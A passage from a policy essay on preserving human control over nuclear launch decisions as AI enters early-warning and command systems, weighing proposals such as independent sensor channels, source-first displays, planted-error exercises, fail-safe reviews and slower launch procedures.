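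Defenders of the simple rule can fairly say that it clearly excludes the scheme Lowther and McGiffin proposed, in which software would choose a response and carry it out, as well as a system that would launch unless somebody cancelled in time. Schwartz and Horowitz found that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible, which gives leaders a reason to build such systems, and a public promise to follow the rule makes building them harder.

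A person can also refuse for reasons that were never in the data. Petrov thought an attack with five missiles made no sense. A president might remember a private conversation with the other leader, or be unwilling to kill millions of people based on a phone call. These safeguards are unreliable, but a fully automatic system would have none of them.

A simple commitment is also easier to negotiate. In 2021, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Biden and Xi later agreed to something close to this in one sentence, when their governments agreed on little else. They might still be negotiating if they had first tried to define meaningful control. A plain rule is easier to enforce inside a government, too. An official who discovered a plan for automatic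 retaliation would know that it broke the promise, whereas officials could argue for years about whether a display gave officers enough information.

The simple rule is worth keeping. It does harm only if governments treat it as proof that they have dealt with the rest of the problem. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. There are many possible safeguards, and they differ a lot in what they would let a person check.

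### Seeing behind the assessment

Governments could give officers a separate channel for unprocessed sensor data, so that they can compare the AI's assessment with readings that have not passed through the same software. This would help most with faults like the one of November 1979, when officers used direct lines to the sensors to establish that the attack shown on NORAD's displays was false. It would also let officers notice a launch that a classifier had wrongly filtered out.

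A second channel would have considerable drawbacks. The new satellites will form tracks on board, so engineers would have to reserve bandwidth to send at least some original images to the ground. The centres would need people who could read those images, and those people would need regular practice, because crews would lose a skill they used only once a decade. Crews would also lose some of the speed they gain from seeing all the data in one place, and attackers would have another line to interfere with.

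In a more limited version, the ground station could attach to each alert that might reach the president only the few images in which the heat source first appeared. These would let an experienced operator judge the alert itself, but would not reveal what the software had missed elsewhere.

A display could first show the source of each claim and any conflicting sensor readings, then give the overall conclusion last. An officer could then see within seconds if a "high confidence" conclusion rested on one satellite. The Senate committee's defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), contains a section on sourcing requirements for AI outputs, so legislators are at least aware of the problem. Changing the display is one of the cheapest proposals, as long as designers build in the record of sources from the start.

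The main risk is that officers give too much weight to the disagreement. Suppose six sensors should all detect a real attack, and each has a 5% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses is:

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

In about a quarter of real attacks, the top of the screen would therefore show a sensor whose reading conflicted with the others. An enemy could jam one sensor to make this more likely. The display should show whether the conflicting sensor was working and whether the missile should have been in its view by then.

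Summaries should also show dissent among human analysts. If one analyst of five thinks the launch is a test, a summary might reduce this to "analysts assess an attack is likely". Showing the minority view separately would give the president something specific to ask about. Commanders may object that a president with seven minutes needs their best judgement rather than a discussion. That is fair for the spoken briefing, where one sentence on the main disagreement would be enough.

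### Limits on the software

A rule could forbid officers from reporting high confidence in an attack unless a person had confirmed at least one detection using data the AI had not processed. This would require every officer, not only the careful ones, to perform the most useful check. It would also protect an officer who wanted to wait when a superior was pressing for an answer.

The rule would slow recognition of attacks that only the software can detect. If people could confirm 95% of real attacks in time, reports of the other 5% would reach the president with less confidence than they deserved. This is tolerable for a retaliatory launch, since submarines could still respond later. But lower confidence would be a poor reason to delay moving the president to safety or warning troops to take cover. The rule should therefore apply only to steps towards a launch, and leave commanders free to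 take reversible precautions on weaker evidence.

The rule should count independent routes, not sensors, because the same software might handle both the satellite and the radar data.

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to build firebreaks into their command systems, so that no step towards nuclear use can happen until a person approves it. For example, states would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from the systems that launch weapons, so that a software fault or cyberattack could not turn a false alarm directly into a launch.

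This is a sound precaution, but it would not help anyone check the warning. A president who believed a false assessment could still order a launch despite the gap. The precaution would add less in the United States, where crews already check that an order is genuine, than in a country that was building an automated response. It also conflicts to some extent with the Pentagon's plan to integrate nuclear and conventional command systems. Kimball considers that plan dangerous regardless, because software meant for conventional operations could be misconfigured and affect nuclear ones.

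Kimball and Gillibrand both want people rather than software to choose nuclear targets. Kimball would also ban the use of AI to revise targets during a war. People who chose each target themselves would at least have to consider what was there, although an outdated database could still mislead them.

Opponents have a stronger case here than on launch. General Cotton and Peters both want software to help with strike options, and a slow planner with an outdated map is not obviously safer than a fast program with a current one. A better compromise than a full ban may be to let software search a target list for mistakes, such as a school or a hospital, but not add targets to it. Neither Gillibrand's bill nor Kimball's proposal explicitly makes that distinction.

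### Exercises with planted errors

An officer who reviews the output of accurate software may encounter only one mistake in 50 shifts, as in the earlier example. If trainers also planted one every five shifts, the officer would encounter about 11 in those 50 shifts and have more reason to keep checking.

Commanders could also use the exercises to measure how well their oversight works. If crews caught 80 of 100 planted mistakes, their true detection rate would probably be between about 71% and 87%. Governments that promise human control currently have no such figure, or at least have not published one. Exercises could also test for omissions by removing a real launch from a recorded data stream to see whether crews notice.

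Planting errors on live screens would be dangerous, because a fake attack could spread as the test data did in November 1979. Crews used to fake attacks might also mistake a real one for a test. Trainers could avoid both problems by using a separate simulator, but the crew would then know it was an exercise and would probably look harder than usual, making the measured rate of caught errors too high. Trainers could reduce this bias by planting only routine mislabelled tracks during ordinary work, with hidden markers to stop them from spreading beyond the room, and keeping simulated attacks for the simulator. Even this would need very good engineering.

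Presidents and their advisers need such exercises more than crews do, since most have had little practice. A trainer could give them a briefing that reports "high confidence" but no radar detection, then see whether anyone asks which sensors agreed. Leaders are busy, and their staff may fear that a bad performance would leak to the press or to an adversary, but half an hour twice a year still seems a modest demand on someone who can order a nuclear strike.

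### Reviews before the crisis

Some faults take engineers weeks to find, so no officer could catch them during an alarm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, has urged nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews. In such a review, a government searches its own weapons, warning and command systems for ways an accident, cyberattack or false alarm could lead to nuclear use. Reviewers could look for software, power supplies and communication lines that supposedly independent sensors share, because even a little sharing removes most of the reassurance that agreement between sensors gives.

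A government can do this kind of review alone, without trusting or even telling its rivals. But a list of weak points would be valuable to an enemy, so few people would see it, and officials might ignore findings that embarrassed them. The review would also go out of date quickly if contractors kept updating the AI. Reviewers would need to return after every major update, which would slow updates down, though that is arguably a benefit for nuclear warning.

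The Federation of American Scientists proposes a common framework for assessing the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command. Gillibrand's bill shows what such a framework might require. Before using a high-risk system, the Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions, including against an adversary where possible. It would also have to record the system's known limits and ways of failing, set out what crews should do if it broke down, and keep logs for later investigations. A very senior official would have to approve the system in writing, and Congress would normally be notified 15 days before its first use. Companies would have 72 hours to report that someone had poisoned a model's training data.

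Such a framework would mainly let officials check whether a system suited its purpose. It might stop a commander considering retaliation from being given a missile-defence tool, which has a low threshold for alerts. It would also produce a written list of the system's weaknesses, but someone would have to pass that list on to the officer on duty. No test can include data from a real nuclear attack, and people may come to treat the framework as paperwork for getting their project approved.

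The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to make sure that autonomous weapons and military AI work against enemies who adapt, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could be valuable if it covered warning software, because outsiders have had few figures on false alarms since the mid-1980s.

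Opponents of these requirements mostly object to the delay. The Trump administration wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and its supporters can point out that China and Russia will not wait for American officials to approve each system. This is a serious argument for drones, where a better model could win a battle, but a much weaker one for nuclear warning. The United States could lose a great deal by installing a bad warning classifier, and it gains little from having one a year before Russia does.

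Kimball also proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they have done to reduce the risks. Other governments could then ask whether a promise of human control covered warning software, and notice if the answer changed. They could not inspect the software, so a state could lie. Military planners will also fear that honest reports would help an enemy attack their systems. But a report could be useful without technical detail. Disclosing whether a language model writes any part of the assessment that reaches a head of state would be progress, since no government has publicly explained this.

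### More time

Every check becomes easier if the leader does not have to launch before the enemy's warheads land. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. If the United States did, a president could wait for late radar detections, corrections from the sensor sites and finally reports from the satellites that detect nuclear explosions. This would allow more checking than any change to the display or the software.

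Barrett and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of the benefit. In a crisis with 21 possible threats, doubling the time for each from ten minutes to 20 cut the chance of an unresolved alarm from 70% to 7%. With 30 minutes, the same formula gives:

1 − (1 − e^(−30/3.5))²¹ ≈ 0.004

That is about 0.4%, though the formula is too rough for this figure to be very useful by itself. By then any missiles from Russia would have started to land, and the impacts would settle the question.

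Chambers and colleagues object that giving up prompt retaliation would weaken deterrence. The president could also lose hundreds of missiles, and possibly the means to command the rest. Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Some American allies would dislike that because they rely on the threat of nuclear use against a large conventional invasion.

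Losing the silo missiles would matter less if orders were certain to reach submarines. Spending on communications that survive an attack may therefore do more for human control than spending on faster analysis. The United States would have to spend a large sum on these communications before it could safely slow its launch decisions much.

A rival could never be certain that Washington had changed its procedures, which weakens the case for a treaty. The case for the change itself still holds, because a president who waits for better evidence is less likely to start a war by mistake, whatever Russia does.

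A smaller reform would keep the ability to launch on warning but make it easier not to use it. The briefing could list waiting among the president's options and state what the country would lose by waiting, perhaps 400 silo missiles but not the submarines at sea. In Weiner's survey experiment, more people declined to launch when waiting was on the list. Officers who want a quick decision may see this as steering the president towards delay, though listing only strikes also influences the choice. A president can ask for this change without a treaty, a new law or new software.
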